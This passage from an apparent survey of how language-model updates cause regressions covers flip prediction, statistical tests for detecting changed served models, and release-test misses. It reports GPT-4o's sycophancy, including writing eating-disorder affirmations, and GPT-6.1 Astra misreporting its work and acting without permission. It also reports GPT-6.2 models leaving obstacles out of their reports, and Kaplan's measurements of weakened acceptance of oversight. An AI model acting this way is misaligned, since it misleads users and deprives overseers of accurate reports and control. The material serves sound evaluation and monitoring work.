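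Suppose the new model writes a program and gives its tokens an average log-probability of −0.3, while the old model gives the same tokens −0.9. The difference, 0.6, is the likelihood drift. It means the new model favours an answer the old one would have been unlikely to write. Intuitively, such answers might be more likely to be wrong.

A signal is useful only if adding it to confidence improves the prediction of negative flips. Sheng and Lu therefore trained one simple predictor on confidence alone and another on confidence plus one signal, then compared their AUCs on held-out inputs. The AUC here is the probability that a predictor ranks a random negative flip above a random answer that stayed correct.

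On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone gave an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85. Comparing the two versions' probabilities for the answer options raised the AUC to nearly 1, but this is almost true by definition, because the tests included only questions the old model had got right, and any changed choice there is a negative flip.

On the harder mathematics test, likelihood drift improved the prediction by 0.055 to 0.079 for three updates and made almost no difference for the other two. It rarely helped on GSM8K, the easier test. It helped most often on programs, but it also made the predictions worse for some updates. Combining several signals rarely worked better than the best one alone.

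Sheng and Lu hypothesise that the form of the answer explains this. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence in it contains most of the useful information, whereas a program can be fluent and still fail because of one line. Their hypothesis does not explain why the best signal also varied between updates on the same test.

The programming results are too uncertain to settle the question. HumanEval produced only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, so each of the five test rounds contained about two to four. With 10 flips and 33 answers that stayed correct, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.10, which is larger than most of the gains. The largest gains came from the Gemma update, where confidence had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing. The second programming test had 17 to 40 flips per update. Sheng and Lu also used one answer from each version at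 temperature 0, so some of the flips they tried to predict may be noise.

The old model's confidence does not reliably predict negative flips. On MMLU-Pro, they were clearly more common where the old model had been unsure, but on HumanEval its confidence predicted them little better than chance (AUC 0.44 to 0.64).

In real use, the developer doesn't know which of the old model's answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUC of confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, where going back to the old model would not help. The AUC fell less in some comparisons between versions. For the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5, the AUC of likelihood drift on HumanEval fell from 0.80 to 0.76.

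### Sending risky inputs back to the old model

Sheng and Lu tried out the obvious use of such a signal. They ranked the inputs by risk, gave the riskiest 10% to the old model, and left the rest to the new one. The table shows the three cases they chose for the trial:

| Update and test | Flips repaired, version comparison | Flips repaired, confidence | Change in accuracy, version comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
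| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, second programming test | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing inputs at random would repair about 10% of the flips. The signals did better in most cases, but sending an input back to the old model can also undo an improvement. In the Qwen case, this repaired 12 negative flips but lost about 16 answers that the new model had got right. In the Llama case, it repaired eight and lost eight.

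Only the Gemma case shows a clear gain, a net increase of about three correct programs. The old model handled 16 of the 164 problems. It repaired five flips, broke about two correct answers and made no difference to the rest of the 16. Sheng and Lu also chose the signal for each case after seeing how well it worked, whereas a developer would have to choose it on one set of inputs and test it on another. Sheng and Lu present the trial only as a demonstration that the idea can work.

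A hospital might still accept an exchange of eight repairs for eight losses, in order to keep answers that doctors already rely on.

Going back to the old model for every input is usually a worse choice when the new model is better overall. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Updating from Llama 3 to 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7% with one prompt, but going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. The update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 had a higher regression rate of 22.6%.

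The developer has to keep the old model running, as with Cai and colleagues' re-ranking of parses. In the Gemma case, the signal compared the two versions on an answer the old model had written, so the old model had to answer every input, including the 90% that stayed with the new model. Customers of a hosted model generally can't calculate these signals because an API doesn't give them the full probabilities and internal states required.

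*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a system in which a single model answers and a separate check can veto its answer and decline the question. The developer sets the check's threshold based on how many previously correct answers it would discard on images held out from training.

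## 2024–2026: detecting that a served model has changed

To count flips, a tester needs a correct answer for every question. An outside user without those answers can test something simpler, whether today's responses come from the same distribution as last month's. The distribution is the full range of responses a model might give to a prompt, with the probability of each. If the model is open, the user can also compare the service with the published weights.

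*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a statistical test for detecting changes in a served model. To save money, a provider may quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits. It may also fine-tune the model, add a hidden watermark to its text or configure it wrongly, and it need not disclose any of this.

### Model Equality Testing

The tester first picks some prompts. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. They collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from both the reference and the model under test, for a total of 250 from each. They set the temperature to 1 so that the responses reflected all of the model's probabilities, not only its first choices.

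Next, the tester compares continuations of the same prompt in pairs and finds the share of positions at which both have the same character. The distance between the two samples is then:

distance = average match within the reference sample + average match within the service's sample − 2 × average match between the samples

Suppose that, for each source, two of its continuations match at 30% of positions on average, and that two continuations from different sources match at 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

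To check whether a distance of 0.10 could be due to chance, the tester uses a permutation test like Xu and Wu's, shuffling the continuations between the two samples many times and recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 0.10, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

This rule should raise a false alarm in 5% of tests on an unchanged model, and Gao and colleagues measured rates between 4% and 7% on eight models. That is acceptable for a single audit, but at a 5% rate, a customer who ran the test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

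With 250 continuations from each side, the test detected a typical quantised or watermarked version 77.4% of the time. It detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely more often than it raised false alarms. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not changed.

The distance also ignores how characters combine. If one model writes "AA" or "BB" with equal probability, and another writes "AB" or "BA" with equal probability, each has an even chance of an A at either position. The distance between them is therefore zero, although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because measures that detect every difference needed far more samples.

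### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's service for one model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which served four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if its text differed from text generated with the published weights at both full and half numerical precision. The researchers lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats found a difference.

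Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The exact count depends a little on the cutoff. Two of the failures had rejection rates of 58% and 59%, while a Replicate endpoint passed with 48%. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses.)

These results show that the 11 endpoints differed from Meta's weights, but not that they had changed over time. A provider that quantised a model before launch and didn't change it afterwards would also fail the test. To detect a change, the tester has to compare an endpoint's responses with its earlier ones.

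The researchers found one change over time. In October 2024, they noticed that Together had begun using a different template (the fixed text that surrounds each prompt) for Llama 3.1. The new template included the current date, so the model's input changed every day even if its weights stayed the same.

### One response per prompt

A dishonest provider could recognise an audit that repeats the same unusual prompts, and route those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses ordinary user questions and sends each one only once.

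The tester runs the published model locally to generate many responses to each question, and gets one response from the service. For each response, a program finds every token's rank in the local model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and averages the logarithms of these ranks to get a score. If the service's response scores higher than 93 of 100 local ones, its percentile is 0.93.

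When both models are the same, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs a rougher copy that picks unlikely words more often, the percentiles cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test for this kind of unevenness, is used to check whether it could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues report that their test detected more substitutions than Model Equality Testing for the same number of API requests, including when only some requests went to a 4-bit copy. But their test requires a trusted local copy of the model that gives the probability of every token, so a customer cannot use it to check a closed model such as GPT-5.

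### Tracking a single token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, needed much less text. Their program sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token. Some services also return the log probabilities the model gave to its 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, because other customers' requests share the same hardware and change how the numbers round, so the program averages about ten readings for each token before and after a suspected change. It then calculates the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages and uses a permutation test to check whether that difference could be due to chance.

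This can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model once, on one example. Such a step changes nearly all the weights by a tiny amount, and the model uses those weights to respond to "x" even if the example was unrelated. The change is usually far too small to change which token the model picks, but it shifts the probabilities.

Suppose the step raises one token's probability from 30.0% to 30.3%. Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need roughly 370,000 responses from each version to have a good chance of noticing. Someone who could read the token's log probability would need far fewer, because it rises by 0.01. If single readings have a standard deviation of about 0.005, ten readings before and ten after are enough, since the difference is then more than four times its standard error.

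Training an adapter is harder to detect than training the whole model. In the smallest model tested, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on 290 altered copies of five small models. They scored each method by its AUC, which here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878 and Model Equality Testing 0.670, though the margins of error for tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely. At GPT-4.1's prices, reading each prompt once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 for tracking, $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra questions. At that rate, it takes several hours to gather the evidence for an alarm.

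| | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | Log-probability tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed from the service** | Text | Text | Log probabilities |
| **Compared with** | Published weights or earlier responses | Published weights, run locally | Earlier readings |
| **Requests to the service** | About 250 per test | One per prompt | About 10 before and 10 after |
| **Cost** | Under $1 per audit | API requests plus running the model locally | $0.14 a year |
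| **Example of a small change detected** | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time | A 4-bit copy serving part of the traffic | One step of full fine-tuning |

The main obstacle to tracking is access to log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 returned them. A provider could also hide an update by storing its old response to the prompt "x" and continuing to return it.

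### Suspected changes in live services

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues took hourly readings from 189 endpoints run by ten providers. Hourly tests with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint a year, so they used a much stricter rule. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24 and counted a change only if the test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

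They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were probably 35 separate events. Open models accounted for 34 of the 37, but they also made up most of the endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, though about six would have been expected at the average rate.

A log-probability shift of 1.0 means a token has become 2.7 times more or less likely. One step of fine-tuning would almost certainly cause a much smaller shift, so the live study could have missed many small updates.

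No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably trivial. At a Chutes endpoint, the token probabilities stayed the same but the text of the tokens changed, which suggests that the software was converting the model's output into text differently.

### Models that call tools

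Services for agents sometimes return only the tool the model has chosen, without any text to compare. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends auditing to this case by offering models several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and recording which one they pick. With 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models.

When the researchers added a system prompt to an unchanged model, their test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for the rank-based test. These reports are errors if the goal is to detect whether the provider swapped the model. Many of them would count as correct for a customer who wants to know whether responses have changed, since a new system prompt can change behaviour as much as new weights.

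### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Distribution tests don't show what kind of behaviour has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly in 20-turn conversations, in which another language model, Kimi K2, played a user who is losing touch with reality. Each conversation began with one of 14 messages about matters such as secret signals or vaccine conspiracies. GPT-5 graded every reply from the tested model for four helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. Each instance scored 1 to 3 points according to its strength.

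Kirgis and colleagues ran these conversations in early October 2025 with "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias for the model then used in ChatGPT. They compared the results with conversations that SpiralBench, an earlier benchmarking project, had run in mid-August from the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behaviour outscored helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In October, they report, helpful behaviour outscored harmful behaviour by a margin of the same order of magnitude. Their human graders found a smaller margin in the October conversations, with 5.05 points per reply for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful.

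An update behind the alias is the most obvious explanation, and OpenAI's description of the alias allows for it. But the comparison can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or safety filter. The two runs also came from different projects. Kimi K2, which wrote the user's half of every conversation, is a served model too, so a change by its provider could also have affected the results. Small differences early in a conversation can grow over 20 turns, and with only one conversation per opening in each month, there is no baseline for how much conversations vary by chance.

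ChatGPT-4o's scores stayed about the same between the two runs, which makes a general change in the user or the grader less likely. But ChatGPT-4o is an imperfect control, because it scored so badly in October (12.70 points for harmful behaviour and 0.29 for helpful) that a slightly different user might not have affected it much. Still, a reversal this large probably reflects some change on OpenAI's side. Settling the matter would have required rerunning both sets of conversations in the same week with a saved August model, which an alias doesn't provide.

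Tests through the API can also miss what happens on a chatbot's website. In October, ChatGPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 7.40 on the website, much lower than through the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of pseudo-science, and found a change that appeared only on the website. In October 2025, the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, while the API's average stayed at 24.8. In November, Elon Musk shared a post that cited sources inside xAI as saying Grok's system prompts had been updated, but xAI published no account of this.

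### An alarm without harm, and harm without an alarm

Suppose a provider moves a model to newer graphics cards that round numbers slightly differently. For the prompt "x", the probability of the most likely token falls from 90.0% to 89.1%, and its log probability from −0.105 to −0.115. If readings normally vary by 0.003, a day of hourly readings will clearly show the change. But at temperature 0 the model still outputs the same token, and customers get nearly the same answers. A few answers will change where two tokens were almost equally likely, some for the better and some for the worse.

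Suppose the provider doesn't change the model but adds a rule that sends questions about drug doses to a cheaper model, which gets a third of them wrong. If one request in 1,000 is about doses, a service with 100,000 requests a day will give about 33 wrong answers daily. Log-probability tracking with the prompt "x" and tests with Wikipedia fragments would both miss the change, because those prompts still go to the old model. Even a random sample of 250 prompts from real traffic would have only a 22% chance of including a dose question, and one unusual response among 250 would hardly affect the result.

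The size of a detected difference is also a poor guide to harm. Gao and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 8B solved 20 programming problems at different providers:

| Version | Differed from the published weights | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, full precision | – | 67% |
| Published weights, half precision | – | 39% |
| Azure | No | 72% |
| Fireworks | Yes | 68% |
| Amazon | Yes | 52% |
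| Groq | Yes | 26% |
| Perplexity | Yes | 6% |

Fireworks failed the test every time but solved about as many problems as the full-precision model. A provider running the half-precision weights would have passed, because the researchers accepted them as a reference, but would have solved only 39% of the problems. Across all the versions they compared, the distance between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

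A customer therefore needs one test to detect a change and another to judge its effect. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running the cheap monitor constantly and starting fuller tests when it raises an alarm. The dose example shows why a regression suite also needs to run on its own schedule and to score the most important requests separately.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked his drift test by first comparing two samples from the same model to confirm that it found no difference. He then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of the advice that was subtly harmful, to see how much change the test could detect. The test reliably found shifts of a few percentage points in particular behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests, that a single overall score would have missed.

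One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved no worse after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice alone, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Log-probability tracking would very likely have detected that the weights had changed, but a behavioural test in the default setting would have shown no problem. An operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would have exposed users to the worse behaviour.

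## 2025–2026: what developers' own release tests caught and missed

A developer has both versions of a model before an update goes live and can hold the new one back, while a customer can test the update only afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described updates that passed their release tests and then drew complaints from users.

### GPT-4o becomes too agreeable

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a sycophantic version, which flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

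OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post gives results for a model trained without one of the changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

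OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly about malicious users; none tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

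The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model to earn better ones. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial whether or not its advice was good.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

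OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat personality, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results look good. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce such updates in future and list their known limitations. Its API customers had lacked this kind of information in 2023.

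### Faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run the company's models. Pinning a snapshot did not protect customers from these faults.

| Fault | Began in 2025 | Models | What went wrong | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | September 4 |
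| Server settings | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | September 2 |
| Choice of next token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most likely token sometimes disappeared | September 4 |

Anthropic's engineers exposed the last fault when they removed a workaround. To pick each token, the software finds the most likely candidates and chooses among them at random. Anthropic found the candidates with a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the top token sometimes vanished at temperature 0, and they added the workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in rounding, and removed it. But the workaround had also been masking a separate bug in the approximate method,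 which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates.

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 97% and the bug removes "Paris" from the candidates, the output has to come from the remaining 3%. The bug depended on how many requests the chips were handling together and which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A single pass through a test suite could easily miss it.

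The routing fault was hard to see because it at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If a fifth of the misrouted answers were wrong as a result, accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points, or one or two questions in a test of 1,000. An unchanged model's score can vary by more than that from one run to the next.

On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted during the whole period. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Breaking test scores down by topic would not have revealed this, because the affected requests were linked by server.

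Anthropic tested the changes before release with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trials on small groups. None of these showed the decline that users later reported. Anthropic says this was because its tests were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints began in early August but at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company began investigating only late that month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change.

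Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Live tests matter most for the routing fault, because a test sent straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the router is sending requests to the wrong one.

The company also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. The report explains the three faults in detail but lacks the data an outsider would need to check that denial.

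### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the software around its models. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so a customer's regression tests run through the API would not have caught them.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users said they preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests had detected the loss, but the company misjudged how much it would matter to users.

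The second change, on March 26, was meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it hard to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

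Anthropic had undone both changes by April 14, when Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. It made the third mistake two days later, when it released Opus 4.7 with a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

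The company doesn't say how many tasks that test contained or whether 3% means percentage points. It also ran several tests, and the score on any of them could have dropped by chance. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop, and removing one line of a prompt does little harm if the drop was due to chance.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt, and to release more gradually any changes that might reduce intelligence. It also plans to have more staff use the exact version customers get. When it ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code from March, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not using Opus 4.6. The trial covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, so it gives little evidence of how many others the reviewer would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

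### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests stopped a release in September 2026. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

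The model had improved in other ways, including showing less of what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up too soon. Jain described a trade-off between staying within what the user authorised and persisting with difficult tasks. This improvement and one of the regressions may have the same source, since a model that learns to keep going when it meets obstacles may also learn to act without permission. A single score that averaged the two could have stayed level despite the regression.

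Nearly all the details come from that one interview. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, relies on the Journal and adds that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision. The press accounts don't name the tests or give their sizes, their scores or the threshold for release. They also can't show how much harm the decision prevented, because the public never used the model.

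The decision fits the policy OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o update. Before May 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

However, finding a regression doesn't always stop a release. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes from OpenAI's system card for those models, a document that describes their safety tests. OpenAI had found that both were easier to jailbreak, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. It released them even though they were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

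### A known change, measured

The developers' reports contain too few numbers to show how large a regression their tests could have missed. Kaplan could measure this in his October 2026 experiment with harmful medical advice because he caused the changes himself. He fine-tuned each copy of Qwen3.5-9B or Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers. He compared the copies trained on harmful answers with one trained only on correct answers, so the effects of fine-tuning itself would not count as drift.

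His preliminary run tested Qwen with 282 prompts covering seven kinds of behaviour. After Qwen was trained on harmful answers alone, its overall share of acceptable replies fell by 2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from an 8.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. But the share fell by about 18 points on prompts about self-interest, which test whether a model turns down more resources, access or independence than its task needs. It also fell by about 16 points on prompts about accepting human oversight, though that result was borderline.

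If the seven kinds counted equally, those two falls alone would lower the average by (18 + 16) / 7 ≈ 4.9 points. Averaging therefore made the falls look much smaller, and small rises in the other kinds must have offset about half of the remaining drop.

The largest of seven changes tends to be an overestimate, so Kaplan repeated the test with new prompts. He used 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings, and asked everything twice. This time the fall was 12 points, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 17. He treated the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent observations, which avoids the false precision of the CheckList tests on BERT.

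Those results are for Qwen with its reasoning on. The table shows how the two settings compare at each harmful share:

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
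| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The self-interest columns give changes in percentage points. The medical columns give the share of harmful replies to 240 questions that Kaplan kept out of training.

At a 75% harmful share with reasoning on, Kaplan estimated that any change in self-interest was within about 3 points in either direction, though measurements also varied by up to 3 points between servers. With reasoning off, the same weights gave unacceptable replies on an extra 30% of prompts. Llama, which doesn't reason before it answers, fell by 19 points at the same harmful share.

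A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% share, the fall was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after up to 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off in the middle. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the change, though this result is less certain. Kaplan considered whether the model was planning something harmful in its reasoning and then giving a harmless answer, but under 2% of replies fitted that pattern. He suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect.

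He also examined the models' internal states. In Qwen, an internal measure of power-seeking shifted steadily as the share of harmful content in the training data rose, even where the model's answers with reasoning turned on did not. But training on correct advice alone had already shifted this measure about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model more self-interested.

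Even training on correct advice made some models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's, with reasoning off, fell by 31. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the test had only 35 questions, so the sizes of the drops are rough. Still, this is the part of his study closest to an ordinary update, where a company fine-tunes a model on good data from its own field.

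Both models are small, and Kaplan changed them on purpose, so his results don't show how often changes are hidden in this way in providers' updates. Another language model scored the replies and counted hedged answers as unacceptable, so hedging may account for part of each fall. Two other language models classified the prompts as looking like test questions, which matters if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

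Rare failures are also hard to test for. He calculated that a developer needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a 0.4% rate of bad replies from a 0.9% rate with 80% reliability.

### Why the tests missed these changes

The misses have four main causes, and some cases have more than one:

| Cause | Cases | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No test for the behaviour | GPT-4o's sycophancy, probably Claude Code's length limit | A test written for that behaviour |
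| A loss averaged away | Anthropic's routing fault at 0.8% of requests, Kaplan's seven-part score | Separate scores for each server or behaviour |
| A test run in another configuration | The routing fault, Claude Code's lost reasoning, Kaplan's model with reasoning on | Tests on the live product, in every setting that customers use |
| A warning overruled | GPT-4o's expert testers, Claude Code's lower reasoning default | A rule, agreed beforehand, for what blocks a release |

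Writing more tests would help mainly with the causes in the first two rows. If every test session was short, the tests would almost certainly have missed Claude Code's lost reasoning, however many questions were added. The fault in choosing the next token also fits the third row, because it depended on how busy the chips were, and a test would have had to reproduce that load.

Overruled warnings are the hardest to judge fairly, because only the ones that proved right become well known. OpenAI doesn't say how often its expert testers have felt that something was off about a model that turned out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, blocking a release on every such warning would delay many improvements. OpenAI could measure how often it happens by recording the testers' verdicts before each release and comparing them with later complaints.

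These reports don't show how often release tests fail, because both companies wrote them after users had complained loudly. They leave out faults that users didn't notice or blamed on themselves, and bad updates that a developer's tests stopped without any publicity. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, but the one sycophantic update among them doesn't establish a failure rate of one in five. Calculating a rate would require a complete list of updates, both released and abandoned, and checking each one in the same way.
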